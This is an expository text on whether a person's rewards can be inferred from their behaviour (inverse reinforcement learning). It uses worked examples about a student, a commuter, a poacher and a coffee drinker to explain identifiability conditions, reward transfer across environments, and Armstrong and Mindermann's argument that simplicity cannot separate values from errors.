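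For the student, the matrix has four columns and needs rank 3, which it has with the two discount factors. When only the discount factor changes, the test simplifies to whether the actions differ enough in where they lead. The test would fail if staying and switching led to the same places with the same probabilities.

Rolland and colleagues applied the test to 100 randomly generated cases with 18 states and 5 actions, and the rank was the required 35 every time. They also tried a grid of 100 squares on which the demonstrator moves to a random neighbouring square with probability 0.4 in one environment and 0.2 in the other. The condition held, and the method recovered the reward up to a constant. But the demonstrators were computed policies that followed the assumed decision rule exactly, so the experiments confirm the algebra and provide little evidence about people.

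A deadline can substitute for a second environment. In the last hour before the student goes home, only the immediate reward matters, so her choices reveal how much she prefers staying to switching in each place. An hour earlier, she also considers where she will be for the last hour, and the difference in her choices shows how much that location matters to her. Under the first reward, she stays in the library with probability 0.80 in both hours. Under the second, the probability is 0.81 in the second-to-last hour and 0.86 in the last. Cao and colleagues prove that a record of choices before a deadline identifies the reward up to a constant if the reward is the same at every hour, the observer knows what the final state is worth, and the environment allows enough different paths.

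An assumption about the form of the reward can also help. In some environments, assuming that the student cares only about where she is, and not about walking, would be enough to identify her reward from one policy, but here no such reward can explain her behaviour. It would require her odds of staying in the library multiplied by her odds of staying in the café to equal 1, so someone who stays in the library 80 per cent of the time would stay in the café 20 per cent of the time. Her odds are 4 in the library and 1 in the café, which multiply to 4.

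### When two environments are too alike

If the two environments are identical, the second policy repeats the first, and the rank for the student is only 2. A tiny difference between the environments raises the rank to 3, which satisfies the condition but may not help in practice.

Suppose the discount factor stays at 0.5 and the path between the buildings sometimes floods, so that an attempt to switch succeeds only with probability p. The observer compares her behaviour on a dry path with her behaviour under flooding. Any value of p below 1 identifies the reward, but the calculation divides by 1 − p. If the observer's estimate of the log-odds that she stays in the library is wrong by 0.01, the inferred difference between staying in the café and staying in the library is wrong by 0.02 when p is 0.5. When p is 0.99, it is wrong by 1, more than twice the 0.47 by which the two rewards in the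 table disagree. Even an error of 0.01 is hard to achieve, since it takes about 62,500 recorded choices to bring the standard error down that far.

The observer may also have to estimate the transition probabilities. Rolland and colleagues warn that the rank is very sensitive to small errors in these, so an estimated matrix can pass the test when the true one would fail. As a safeguard, they check that the matrix's second-smallest singular value, which measures how far the matrix is from losing another independent column, exceeds ε√(2|A|) times the larger discount factor. Here ε is the largest possible error in each transition table and |A| is the number of actions. For the student, ε must therefore be below about 0.13 when p is 0.5 and about 0.002 when p is 0.99.

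### What she cannot influence or reach

Some preferences stay hidden however many environments the observer tries. Suppose the student enjoys sunny days. The weather may affect how pleasant the walk is, and the observer can learn about that. But she enjoys the sunshine itself whether she stays or switches, so that enjoyment doesn't affect what she does. Rolland and colleagues prove that if any part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including her actions, the observer cannot identify the full reward from any number of demonstrators, even if that part behaves differently in each environment.

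Such variables are common in economics. One of their examples is a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity rises and falls at random. The model has 400 states, so the rank condition requires a rank of 799, but two environments with different amounts of randomness give only 552. The observer can make up the shortfall with information that does not come from the firm's behaviour, namely that the reward is a weighted sum of sales, the capital left after depreciation, and investment. The two environments then identify all three weights exactly, with no free constant.

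How much the hidden part matters depends on what the observer wants to do. The observer can ignore the student's love of sunshine when advising her on where to spend her afternoon, but not when advising her on which city to move to, because the move would give her a choice over the weather that she has never had.

Most of these results assume a finite list of states, which excludes continuous quantities such as the position of a robot arm. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends the description of the identified set to continuous states and actions, for tasks with a fixed number of steps. In one fixed environment, two rewards lead to the same distribution of trajectories exactly when they differ by potential shaping plus a change that affects only situations with probability zero. The potential is now a function on a continuous space,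 so the ambiguity can have infinitely many dimensions. The probability-zero change means that behaviour gives no information about rewards in places the demonstrator never reaches.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider rewards that are weighted sums of known features. They prove that the same changes to the weights leave behaviour unchanged, whatever the true weights are. An observer can therefore work out which preferences could be inferred from the recordings before knowing anything about what the demonstrator wants.

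### A demonstrator who never errs

The student's inconsistency has been doing a lot of work. Because she sometimes leaves the library, the observer can measure how strongly she prefers to stay. Suppose instead that she is perfectly optimal, always stays in the library and always leaves the café. With γ at 0.5, her behaviour establishes only two inequalities:

3 r(A,stay) ≥ 2 r(A,switch) + r(B,switch)

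r(A,stay) + r(B,switch) ≥ 2 r(B,stay).

Both rewards in the table satisfy these inequalities, and so does any reward close enough to either of them. A second environment would add more inequalities and rule out some candidates. Unlike with the soft-optimal student, it would not usually supply an equation that fixes a number.

Well-chosen inequalities can still approximate the reward as closely as the observer likes. Amin and Singh give a two-stage procedure for an experimenter who can build any environment from a given set of states and watch an optimal demonstrator in each. They assume that the reward depends only on the state.

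The first is a knockout tournament. The experimenter pairs up the states and, in each pair, lets the demonstrator stay in one state or move to the other. Her choice shows that she values the chosen state at least as much as the other. One experiment can test every pair at once, so each round halves the number of candidates for the best state. A second tournament finds the worst state.

The second stage compares every other state with the best and worst states. In state s, one action keeps her there permanently, and the other sends her permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. If she takes the gamble, s is worth no more than the gamble's average value, and if she declines, it is worth no less. The experimenter then adjusts α and repeats the test, halving the range of possible values each time. Each experiment can test all these states at once, using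 a different α for each.

With 100 states, the method takes 21 experiments: seven for each of the two tournaments, and seven more to narrow every value to within 1% of the distance between the worst and best values. The number of experiments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error as a fraction of that distance.

The experimenter still doesn't learn the zero point or the unit of the reward, and a constant reward still fits every choice. Amin and Singh therefore guarantee an accurate answer only if the true reward isn't constant. If the demonstrator is soft-optimal, the observer can learn the unit, because larger rewards make her choices less random. But this works only if the observer knows how random she is for a given reward. This is set by λ, the number that multiplies log π in the general form of the identified-set formula, and Cao and colleagues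 assume that the observer knows it.

Amin and Singh accept that nobody can rearrange a real person's world this freely. They also study an experimenter who can only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, where one square has a reward of 10, five have a reward of 1 and the rest have none. They tried 1,300 ways of inferring the reward from a single maze, and even the best was off by more than 5 on at least one square. To choose a series of mazes, they propose a greedy rule that always picks the maze guaranteed to eliminate the largest volume of remaining possible rewards. They prove that this rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments than the best possible strategy. However, it cannot resolve an ambiguity that remains in every available maze.

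### Whether the reward stays the same

All of these methods assume that the environment changes while the reward and the decision rule stay the same. Cao and colleagues motivate their work with the economist Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people adapt their behaviour when a government changes its policy, so patterns in their past behaviour are a poor guide to what they will do under new rules. Their rewards may be a better guide, if these are more stable than their behaviour.

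The observer can partly check this. When only the discount factor changes, the product of the student's odds of staying in the library and her odds of staying in the café must be the same in both recordings, because the unknown gap in soft values cancels out. It is 4 in both. If the second recording had shown her staying with probability 0.9 in the library and 0.5 in the café, the product would have been 9, and no single reward could have explained both recordings. Larger problems allow more of these checks. With n states and k actions, two environments that satisfy the rank condition provide n(k − 2) + 1 checks, or 201 for the 100-square grid.

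The check can't detect an error in the discount factor, because the product of the odds doesn't depend on it. Suppose the discount factor really rose from 0.5 to 0.9, but the observer believes it rose to 0.7. The equations still have a solution, and the resulting reward reproduces both recordings perfectly, but it implies that the student prefers staying in the café to staying in the library by 0.55, when she likes them equally. The observer can look up opening hours, but usually can't look up how much a person cares about the future, and would have to learn that from somewhere else.

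It also matters whether the reward is attached to an action or to its outcome. In the flooding example, we assumed that the student dislikes *setting out* for the café, but she might instead dislike *arriving* there. Cao and colleagues point out that this distinction makes no difference in a single environment, because the observer can average over where each action leads. It does matter across environments. If the rewards in the table belong to the moves she actually completes, the expected reward for trying to switch depends on the chance of a flood, and the two rows predict the same behaviour at every value of p. The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) cancels whatever the odds of reaching s′, so an observer couldn't tell the two rewards apart by varying the chance of a flood. Changing the discount factor could still distinguish them, because shaping that cancels at 0.5 doesn't cancel at 0.9.

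The theorems apply to two demonstrators with the same reward, but two people who live in different environments may well want different things. Rolland and colleagues suggest following one person who adapts as their environment changes over time. That makes it more plausible that the reward stays the same, but adapting takes time. A student who has spent years walking between the same two buildings knows what each choice leads to, but she won't know this on the first day of a flood. The observer would learn most from the environments least like those the student is used to, but she is also most likely to misjudge the consequences of her actions there.

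Rolland and colleagues acknowledge that people do not follow the idealised soft-optimal rule. They show that their results extend to a broader family of rules, which replace the entropy term with another strongly convex function, but leave open whether any of these describes people better. The observer would still have to know which rule the person follows, and the person would have to follow it in both environments. Suppose the student chooses more carefully during exams, so that λ halves while her reward and everything else stay the same. The product of her odds rises from 4 to 16. The observer can tell that something has changed, but not whether λ halved or all her rewards doubled, because either would change her behaviour in the same way.

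## The claim that an incomplete reward can be enough

An observer may be unable to tell whether a student has become more careful or all her rewards have doubled. The observer can still tell her where to spend the afternoon, because doubling every reward leaves the best plan unchanged. Much of the uncertainty that behaviour leaves about a reward may likewise make no difference to the best plan. If so, the observer needs to know only as much about the reward as its use requires, and further information would not change what anyone does.

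### Groups of rewards

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) turned this idea into a test in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A source of data divides all possible rewards into groups, with two rewards in the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. When the data are perfect observations of behaviour, each group is an identified set. Someone may want to use the reward to answer a question, such as which policy is best. This use is safe if, within each group, all rewards give the same answer. If f(R) is the data that a reward R produces and g(R) is the answer, this means that f(R₁) = f(R₂) always implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

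The woman who walks to work had four possible rewards. Unlimited recordings of her walks can narrow these to one of two pairs, either river view and exercise or shop windows and speed, but cannot show which reward in the pair is hers. An app can still safely show her the better of the two roads each morning, because both rewards in each pair favour the same road. Once the longer third road opens, the app can no longer safely choose among all three, because river view and exercise favour different roads.

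We can also state the test in bits, with Y as the answer to the question. If the use is safe, perfect observation leaves no uncertainty about Y, so Ent(Y|D) = 0 and I(Y;H|D) = 0 for every hint H. The colleague who could say whether the woman cares about surroundings or length provides a full bit about her reward but no information about which of the two roads to show her. The critic of goal completion was therefore right, for safe uses, that a hint adds no information, even if much of the reward remains unknown.

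### Three kinds of demonstrator

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the groups for the three decision rules that IRL methods most often assume. One is perfect optimality, and the other two are soft. The student has so far followed the maximum causal entropy rule, under which she values each action knowing that she will keep acting soft-optimally. Under the Boltzmann-rational rule, she also takes better actions exponentially more often, but she values each action as though she would act perfectly from the next step onwards. With either of the two rewards in her table, a Boltzmann-rational student would stay in the library with probability 0.83 and in the café with probability 0.44, instead of 0.80 and 0.50.

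| Decision rule | Rewards in the same group | Best policy, same environment | Ranking of all policies, same environment | Best policy, changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal, taking every best action | All those with the same best actions in every state | Yes | No, unless there is one state with two actions | No guarantee |
| Boltzmann-rational | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |
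| Maximum causal entropy | Those that differ by potential shaping and redistribution | Yes | Yes | No guarantee |

*Redistribution* applies when the reward depends on where an action leads. It moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the action's average the same, so it can't affect the value of any policy in that environment. Potential shaping does affect the values, but from a given starting point it changes them all by the same amount. Suppose the student starts in the café, with a discount factor of 0.5:

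| Plan | Total under the first reward | Total under the second reward |
|---|---|---|
| Go to the library and stay there | −0.92 | 0.47 |
| Stay in the café | −1.39 | 0 |
| Switch every hour | −2.00 | −0.61 |

The second column is 1.39 higher than the first in every row, so the two rewards give the plans the same order and the same gaps. Under both, she should go to the library, although she leaves the café only half the time. She stays so often because a maximum causal entropy student acts as though variety had value in itself, and her hours in the café are more varied. Skalse and Abate note that such a demonstrator may even take a worse action more often than the best one. If the student stayed in the café 55 per cent of the time, going to the library would still be the better plan by total reward. A machine that planned with any reward from her group would choose the library, but one that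 copied her most frequent choice would choose the café.

Perfect demonstrators leave larger groups of rewards that fit their behaviour. The rocket pilots' flights fit a penalty of 10 for discomfort and 1,000 for death, or the reverse. The gentle trip is best under both rewards, but the worst trip is different under each. This difference matters if the machine doesn't find the best policy. Skalse and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning often isn't guaranteed to find it, so a designer may want a reward that also ranks the alternatives correctly.

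Even for optimal demonstrators, the "yes" holds only if they take every best action at least sometimes. If the student always chose the same one of two equally good actions out of habit, the constant reward would remain in her group, and a machine that planned with it might do anything. If she takes every best action, a constant reward would make her take every action, so any action she never takes rules it out. The recordings must also cover the states where the machine may have to act. A perfect student who starts in the library never leaves it, so her recordings don't show a machine what to do in the café. A soft-optimal student takes every action now and then, so enough recordings will show her in every state she can reach.

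### When the path closes

Suppose building works block the path from the café, so that a student who sets out for the library ends up back at the café. As in the flooding example, she receives the reward for setting out, whether or not she arrives. Neither action now changes where she ends up, so only the immediate reward affects her choice. Under the first reward, setting out and staying are both worth −0.693, so she sets out with probability 0.50. Under the second, setting out is worth 0.470 more than staying, so she sets out with probability 0.62.

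The predictions of other members of the group differ far more. If g is the soft value of the café minus that of the library before the path closed, the log-odds that she sets out are now g/2. The recordings put no limit on g. The predicted probability that she sets out is 99 per cent if g is 10 and 1 per cent if g is −10. The best policy also depends on g, since setting out is better if g is positive and staying is better if it is negative.

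Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. Their example is a grid whose edges wrap around, so someone who walks off the right side reappears on the left. The floor is slippery, so a step to the right lands directly right, up and to the right, or down and to the right, each with probability 1/3. One possible reward gives 1 for each of these landings. Another gives −1 for the direct landing and 2 for each diagonal one. Under both rewards, landings on the left get the same values with the opposite sign, and landings straight up or down get 0. Both rewards average 1 for a step to the right, so they lead to the same behaviour. If the floor dries and every step goes straight, the first reward favours going right and the second favours going left.

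Skalse and Abate measure this kind of disagreement with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove from two rewards any differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale what remains of each to length 1, and take half the distance between the results. A distance of 0 means the two rewards rank all policies identically, and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. After any change in the transition probabilities, however small, every group contains pairs of rewards whose distance in the new environment is 1 or as close to 1 as we like.

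The same is true of a change in the discount factor, provided that the demonstrator's actions affect where she goes. Suppose she can reach a destination directly or by way of a stop. Adding 900 to the reward for going to the stop and subtracting 1,000 from the reward for leaving it makes no difference when γ is 0.9, because the later loss of 1,000 is worth 900 when she chooses. When γ is 0.89, that loss is worth only 890, so the change makes the stop more attractive by 10.

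These theorems concern the worst pair in each group, and they allow rewards of any size. If only one attempt in twenty to leave the café failed, the two rewards in the student's table would predict 0.500 and 0.504. The detour needs rewards of about 1,000 to shift a choice by 10. An observer who could assume that no reward is so large would have much less reason to worry about a small change, but that assumption would have to come from outside the recordings. As Skalse and colleagues point out, the result for transition probabilities also relies on rewards that depend on where an action leads. The student's rewards don't depend on this, but their predictions still differ.

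### Carrying a reward to a new environment

The formula for the identified set shows which changes to the reward are harmless. A reward learned in two environments will work in a third if every change to the reward that leaves behaviour the same in both observed environments also leaves it the same in the third. Rolland and colleagues give a condition on the environments that guarantees this even when the two demonstrators' behaviour doesn't identify the reward. For example, wherever the student can't affect the weather, her love of sunshine doesn't affect her behaviour, so failing to learn it does no harm. By contrast, g can't be inferred from her behaviour before the path closed, but her behaviour afterwards depends on it. Recordings from both sets of opening hours would solve that problem, because they fix g at 0.94, which gives a probability of 0.62 that she sets out.

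If the available recordings don't single out one reward in the group, someone has to choose which one to transfer. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) makes this choice explicit by fixing a normalisation, for example that one action in each state has a reward of zero, before defining the reward to transfer. For the student, setting the reward for staying to zero in both places gives the second reward in the table, which predicts 0.62 for the blocked path. Setting the reward for switching to zero instead gives a different reward in the same group, which predicts 0.42.

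Hao and colleagues offer a better way to estimate the answer once the normalisation is in place. The learner has recordings of the demonstrator in the old environment and records of where actions lead in the new one. The obvious method estimates the reward from the recordings and then uses it to plan in the new environment, so errors in the estimate carry over into the plan. Their method instead solves the equations for both environments together. To a first approximation, this cancels the errors that would otherwise carry over directly from the old environment's equations, although errors from limited data on transitions remain. A test on a simulator of sepsis treatment agreed with the theory. With unlimited data, both methods give the same answer, so solving the equations together makes the estimate more precise but gives no reason to prefer 0.62 to 0.42.

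### A ranger and a poacher

A machine that plans with an inferred reward may also have to use it to predict how someone will respond to the plan. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a leader who commits to a policy and a soft-optimal follower who responds to it. The leader might be a ranger who publishes how often she patrols each part of a park, and the follower a poacher. She only needs an estimate of his reward that leads her to choose patrols nearly as good as those she would choose if she knew the true one. Bergerault and colleagues call the problem of finding such an estimate *strategic identifiability*.

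Suppose she patrols the north on half of all days, and the poacher chooses between north and south without knowing where she is that day. The south is always worth 1 to him. Under one possible reward, the north is worth 4 on days without a patrol and 0 on days with one. Under another, it is always worth 2. The north is worth 2 on average under both rewards, so he goes there with probability 0.73, and no number of observations under this schedule can tell the two rewards apart. If she patrolled the north every day, he would go there with probability 0.27 under the first reward and still 0.73 under the second.

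For the poacher, the patrol schedule is part of the environment, so the ranger can create new environments by changing it. But she doesn't need to learn everything about his rewards. He might dislike days with a northern patrol wherever he hunts, which would lower both of his rewards by, say, 3 on those days. This wouldn't affect his choice under any schedule, so she can't learn about it from his choices and doesn't need to.

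Bergerault and colleagues prove that in some games the leader cannot learn enough by watching the follower respond to a single fixed policy. No method can guarantee from those responses, with probability above one half, that her loss falls below a certain positive amount, whichever policy she uses and however long she watches. Their method instead chooses policies to draw out informative responses. It assumes that the follower's reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and after K interactions the leader's loss is at most on the order of d/√K, ignoring logarithmic factors. In the hardest games, no method can improve on the order of √(d/K). Under both bounds, halving the loss takes about four times as many interactions, but with 100 features the bounds differ by a factor of 10.

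### Doing better than the demonstrator

The obvious objection is that people build these systems to do things the demonstrators didn't do. In his doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (which shares its title with his paper with Abate), Skalse (2025) accepts that an imitator doesn't need to know the demonstrator's true intentions. But someone who wants to understand her motives does. For that use, an incomplete reward is safe only if the rewards that her behaviour can't distinguish differ in ways that don't matter to anybody.

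Lucas's argument about government policy also applies here. Rolland and colleagues note that economists assessing an untried tax on financial transactions need to know what investors want from trading.

The objection is weaker when the machine works in the demonstrator's own environment. An incomplete reward can then be enough to improve on the demonstrator's choices, as in the example of the student in the café, at least if the observer has the right decision rule. But machines often do better than people because they have options that people lack, and adding options changes the environment. For example, a rocket with a stronger engine could make trips that pilots have never had the chance to refuse.

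### Planning over all the rewards that fit

A defender can reply that the machine can keep the whole identified set of rewards, rather than pick one, and look for a plan that does well under every member. Suppose the town closes the river road, and the app must send the woman through the centre or along the third road. If she walks for exercise, the third road is better. If she walks for the river view, she doesn't mind which she takes, because neither road has one. The third road is therefore at least as good under both rewards, and the app can recommend it without learning which she holds.

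When no plan is best under every reward, the machine needs a way to compare risks. It can use *regret*, which is how far a plan falls short of the best plan under the same reward. Total reward is unsuitable because shaping can raise or lower the totals of all plans by any amount. A cautious planner chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the environment where a soft-optimal demonstrator acted, a given plan has the same regret under every reward in her group, so this rule picks the best plan.

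On the student's blocked path, always staying has a regret of g if g is positive, and always setting out has a regret of −g if g is negative. If the observer knows that g lies between −1 and 1, either plan has a worst-case regret of 1, and choosing between them at random each hour reduces it to 0.5. If g could be anything, every plan has unlimited worst-case regret, so comparing worst cases doesn't help the observer choose. Yet the observer could choose perfectly after learning only whether g is positive.

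The rocket example shows how caution can lead to a worse result. Ordinary flights put no upper limit on the penalties for ±2 and ±3, so a cautious machine would take the gentle trip whenever it could, even in the medical emergency, when a faster trip is better. If each turn carried a penalty of 100, the gentle trip would have a total penalty of 1,200, against 950 for the best one. Keeping to what the pilots did makes the machine safe, but also prevents it from doing better than they did.

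The machine could instead weight the rewards by how likely they are and choose the plan with the best average. This avoids the paralysis, but all the rewards in a group predict the recordings equally well, so their relative probabilities stay where the observer first set them. If the observer first thought a love of the river was twice as likely as a wish for exercise, the odds would still be two to one after a lifetime of walks.

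Both kinds of planning also depend on having the right decision rule. If the identified set leaves out the true reward, a plan that is safe under every reward in the set may still be bad for the person it is meant to serve.

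## The claim that behaviour alone can never separate values from errors

An observer who doesn't know a person's decision rule can try to infer both the rule and her reward from her behaviour. Christiano called the most favourable version of this task the "easy goal inference problem". In this version, the observer has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations, and he only has to find a reasonable approximation to what she wants. Christiano considers this problem still wide open, and thinks it would remain very hard even if the person lived in a toy universe and made only simple decisions.

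The table includes her mistakes but doesn't mark them as mistakes. This doesn't matter for prediction, and researchers usually improve a model by making its predictions more accurate. But a machine with a perfectly accurate model of her can only do what she would do. To do better, it has to know which parts of her behaviour to keep and which to discard, so for Christiano the model of her errors is "the main affair". Most IRL methods use a very simple error model, such as the soft-optimal rule. Christiano doubts that an adequate model of human error would be any easier to write down than a complete model of human behaviour. He also doesn't expect cognitive science to settle the matter, because the most principled answer to what a human brain optimises may be "reproductive success" rather than the values the observer wants to infer.

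### Every reward fits

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a version of this difficulty. It assumes that the observer knows the environment and the agent's policy π exactly. An explanation of the policy is a pair (p, R), where R is a reward and p is a decision rule that turns R into π, so that p(R) = π. The rule includes any short-sightedness, forgetfulness and false beliefs the agent has.

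The theorem is that for every policy and every reward, some decision rule produces that policy from that reward. The one-line proof is to choose the rule that produces that policy whatever the reward is. So if the observer allows any decision rule, the identified set contains every possible reward. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a No Free Lunch result, after earlier theorems showing that no optimisation method can outperform others without assumptions about the problem.

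In a forum discussion of *Humans have no values*, a reader argued that behaviour must still reveal something, since it rules out many pairs of decision rule and reward. The reply was that the remaining pairs still include every reward. A small example shows how both can be true. Suppose a man either likes or dislikes coffee, and an observer sees whether he drinks it in the morning and in the evening. He has four possible policies. A decision rule assigns one of these policies to each of the two rewards, so there are 16 rules and 32 pairs. If all the pairs are equally likely at first, the observer's uncertainty is 5 bits.

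The man drinks coffee only in the morning. This leaves eight pairs, so the observer has gained 2 bits of information about the pair. But the man likes coffee in four of the eight and dislikes it in the other four, so the observer has gained no information about R. In one of the eight pairs, he likes coffee and avoids it in the evening by mistake. In another, he dislikes it but can't wake up without it.

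The result is exactly zero because we made all the rules equally likely. In general, the probability of a policy given a reward is

P(π|R) = Σ P(π|R,p) P(p),

where the sum runs over the decision rules and we assume that a person's rule doesn't depend on her reward. An observer who thinks people usually drink what they like will treat the morning coffee as evidence. But he had to choose P(p) before the behaviour could tell him anything about R. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be without some further premise.

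A hint about the rule could supply that premise. Knowing the man's rule gives no information about R on its own, but it gives an observer who also knows the policy 0.75 bits on average. For six of the seven rules that could have produced the policy, knowing both is enough to tell whether he likes coffee. The seventh rule ignores the reward, so it leaves the question open.

### Why more environments do not help

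A second environment was enough to identify the student's reward only because the observer knew her decision rule. If he doesn't know the rule, a new environment shows him more behaviour but also increases the number of rules that could explain it. Suppose the observer also sees whether the man drinks coffee at work. There are now eight policies, 64 rules and 128 pairs, of which 16 fit what he sees. He has gained 3 bits of information about the pair, but the man still likes coffee in exactly half of the 16 that fit.

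A regular rule can cause the same problem as the many rules here that one could call absurd because they connect rewards to actions differently in each place. Suppose a second student's rewards are those of the first with the opposite sign, and she takes actions exponentially more often the worse they are by her own rewards. The two reversals cancel out, so she behaves exactly like the first student at every discount factor and with any risk of flooding. The check on the product of her odds gives 4 in both recordings, as before. No experiment on the two students' behaviour could tell them apart, although what is good for one is bad for the other.

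This can lead a machine to choose a very bad plan. Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 that if any reward is possible, then whatever policy a machine follows, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, take the reward R with the largest gap M between the best and worst policies. If the machine's regret under R is x, its policy is M − x above the worst. Under −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the machine's regret is M − x. Either x or M − x must be at least M/2. Since behaviour can't rule out R or −R when the rule is unknown, watching the person doesn't improve this guarantee.

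### Three explanations nobody wants

Armstrong and Mindermann build three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy in which the person always takes the same action in a given state. Apply them to a woman who always walks to work by the river:

| Her decision rule | Her reward | Which of her choices are mistakes | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | None | Exactly what she does |
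| Follow this policy, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | None | Anything at all |
| Take the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she in fact does, 0 for anything else | All of them | Anything except what she does |

In the top row, she is perfectly rational and her only goal is to do whatever she does. In the middle row, she wants nothing and acts from habit. In the bottom row, she hates every step by the river and takes it anyway.

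The obvious reason to reject these explanations is that they are contrived. Scientists routinely reject contrived theories by appealing to Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* gives the example of a theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity requires. No observation could favour Einstein's theory over this one, but Einstein's is simpler. It makes no practical difference which theory a physicist uses, because their predictions are the same. But two rewards that predict the same human behaviour could lead a machine to do completely different things, so an observer of people needs the razor to pick the right one.

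### Measuring simplicity

To apply the razor, we need a measure of simplicity. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length, in bits, of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million fair coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

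Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. It differs by at most a fixed number of bits between any two languages, but that number can be very large. Someone could design a language in which the program for the correct explanation of a person's behaviour is the single digit 0. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring one in which a few basic operations take little code. These include applying a decision rule to a reward, turning a policy into a reward for following it, and reversing a sign.

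Suppose the simplest pair that fits the person's policy has a program a million bits long. A slightly longer program can run this one, apply the rule to the reward to get the policy, and then turn the policy into any of the three degenerate explanations. If the extra code takes at most c bits, each of the three has a complexity of at most 1,000,000 + c. If c is 200, no explanation of her behaviour can be more than 200 bits simpler than any of the three.

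The same method works on the correct explanation, whatever it is. Reversing the signs of both the rule and the reward gives another pair that fits, and its complexity differs from the original's by at most c. The reversal may not make the program longer, because a program that looks for the largest benefit can be as short as one that looks for the smallest cost. But a machine that mistook the costs for benefits would give the person the outcomes they least want.

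Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. A penalty on slow programs would count against the explanation in the top row of the table, which has to work out what the woman would do again for each action it considers. The explanation in the middle row has to do this only once. Armstrong and Mindermann also show that if decision rules can read a reward's code, a slightly longer rule can recognise the kind of reward in the top row and run her policy directly. Limiting only the reward's complexity would favour the zero reward, and limiting only the rule's complexity would favour the other two explanations. We could instead require the rule and the reward to be about equally complex. This excludes all three explanations, but not a mixture that uses one of them in some states and another in the rest.

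### What the proof leaves out

How much a difference of c bits matters depends on how the observer uses complexity. The standard simplicity prior halves the probability of an explanation for each extra bit, so an explanation that is 20 bits longer than another starts out about a million times less likely. If the reasonable explanation were the simplest, and every degenerate one were 20 bits longer, an observer using Occam's razor would easily find the right answer. The proofs don't exclude this. To show that simplicity favours the degenerate explanations, Armstrong and Mindermann also need the reasonable explanation to be considerably more complex.

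They offer this as a conjecture, supported by an informal argument. A reasonable explanation, as they define it, is one that agrees with human judgements about rationality. They don't try to formalise this definition, because doing so would probably already solve the problem.

Their argument starts from how much a reasonable explanation would have to contain. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. This is an example of *anchoring*, the influence of an irrelevant number on a judgement. Knowing that anchoring exists isn't enough. The explanation would also have to specify how strong it is for each person and each kind of good, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. In effect, it needs a figure for how far the person falls short of her best choice in every state. For the degenerate explanations,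 these figures are trivial, because she loses either 0 at every step or 1 at every step.

Armstrong and Mindermann then consider whether these figures could be worked out from the policy. They cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. People also disagree about the rational choice in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. The order of questions can also affect what people say about their own values. If equally sensible judges can disagree about the same behaviour, choosing between their explanations takes information that the behaviour doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to get from behaviour to values and haven't found one.

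These observations make it very plausible that the reasonable explanation is complex. But the conjecture is that it is more complex than the *simplest* explanation, which must also be very complex because it has to reproduce everything the person would do in any situation. Perhaps the shortest program that does this works by representing what she wants and planning for it imperfectly. The reasonable explanation would then be part of that program, and the degenerate ones would have to copy it and add their own code. The disagreements between judges are some evidence against this, because no single program could contain all their explanations, but it might take only a few bits to specify which judge is right. The failure to find a simple method is weaker evidence, since people can easily overlook a short program.

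The machine-learning conference NeurIPS accepted *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018) and published the reviews of an earlier draft. One reviewer praised the paper's quality and originality. Another thought the central claim was probably true but wanted more rigorous support. This reviewer objected that the draft simply assumed the reasonable explanation was complex and set no upper limit on the constant that corresponds to c. If that constant is large, a vast number of explanations are about as simple as the degenerate ones. The reviewer found the authors' response on the complexity assumption convincing and raised the paper's score, but still saw little new in the No Free Lunch theorem, because Everitt and colleagues had already proved nearly the same thing. The reviewer considered the result about simplicity the important contribution.

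### The information argument

Armstrong later made the point in a way he thought might be simpler, in *Preferences and biases, the information argument*. A person's biases and preferences together contain more information than her behaviour, or even her full policy, so an observer needs information from somewhere else to infer them. Armstrong calls this extra information *normative assumptions*. These assumptions specify what counts as a value or an error, and no observation of behaviour can establish them.

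For the coffee drinker, the argument can be written as an equation. His rule and his reward together determine his policy, so

Ent(p,R) = Ent(π) + Ent(p,R|π).

Subtracting 2 bits from 5 leaves 3, of which 1 is about whether he likes coffee and 2 are about his decision rule.

A commenter asked whether the claim was true, since human behaviour also contains a lot of information, much of which we normally treat as irrelevant to what people believe and want. A reply argued that one explanation, that people are always fully rational and always do what they want, fits all behaviour and is "strictly simpler" than any explanation that includes biases. This goes further than the published proof, which only shows that such an explanation is at most c bits longer than the simplest one.

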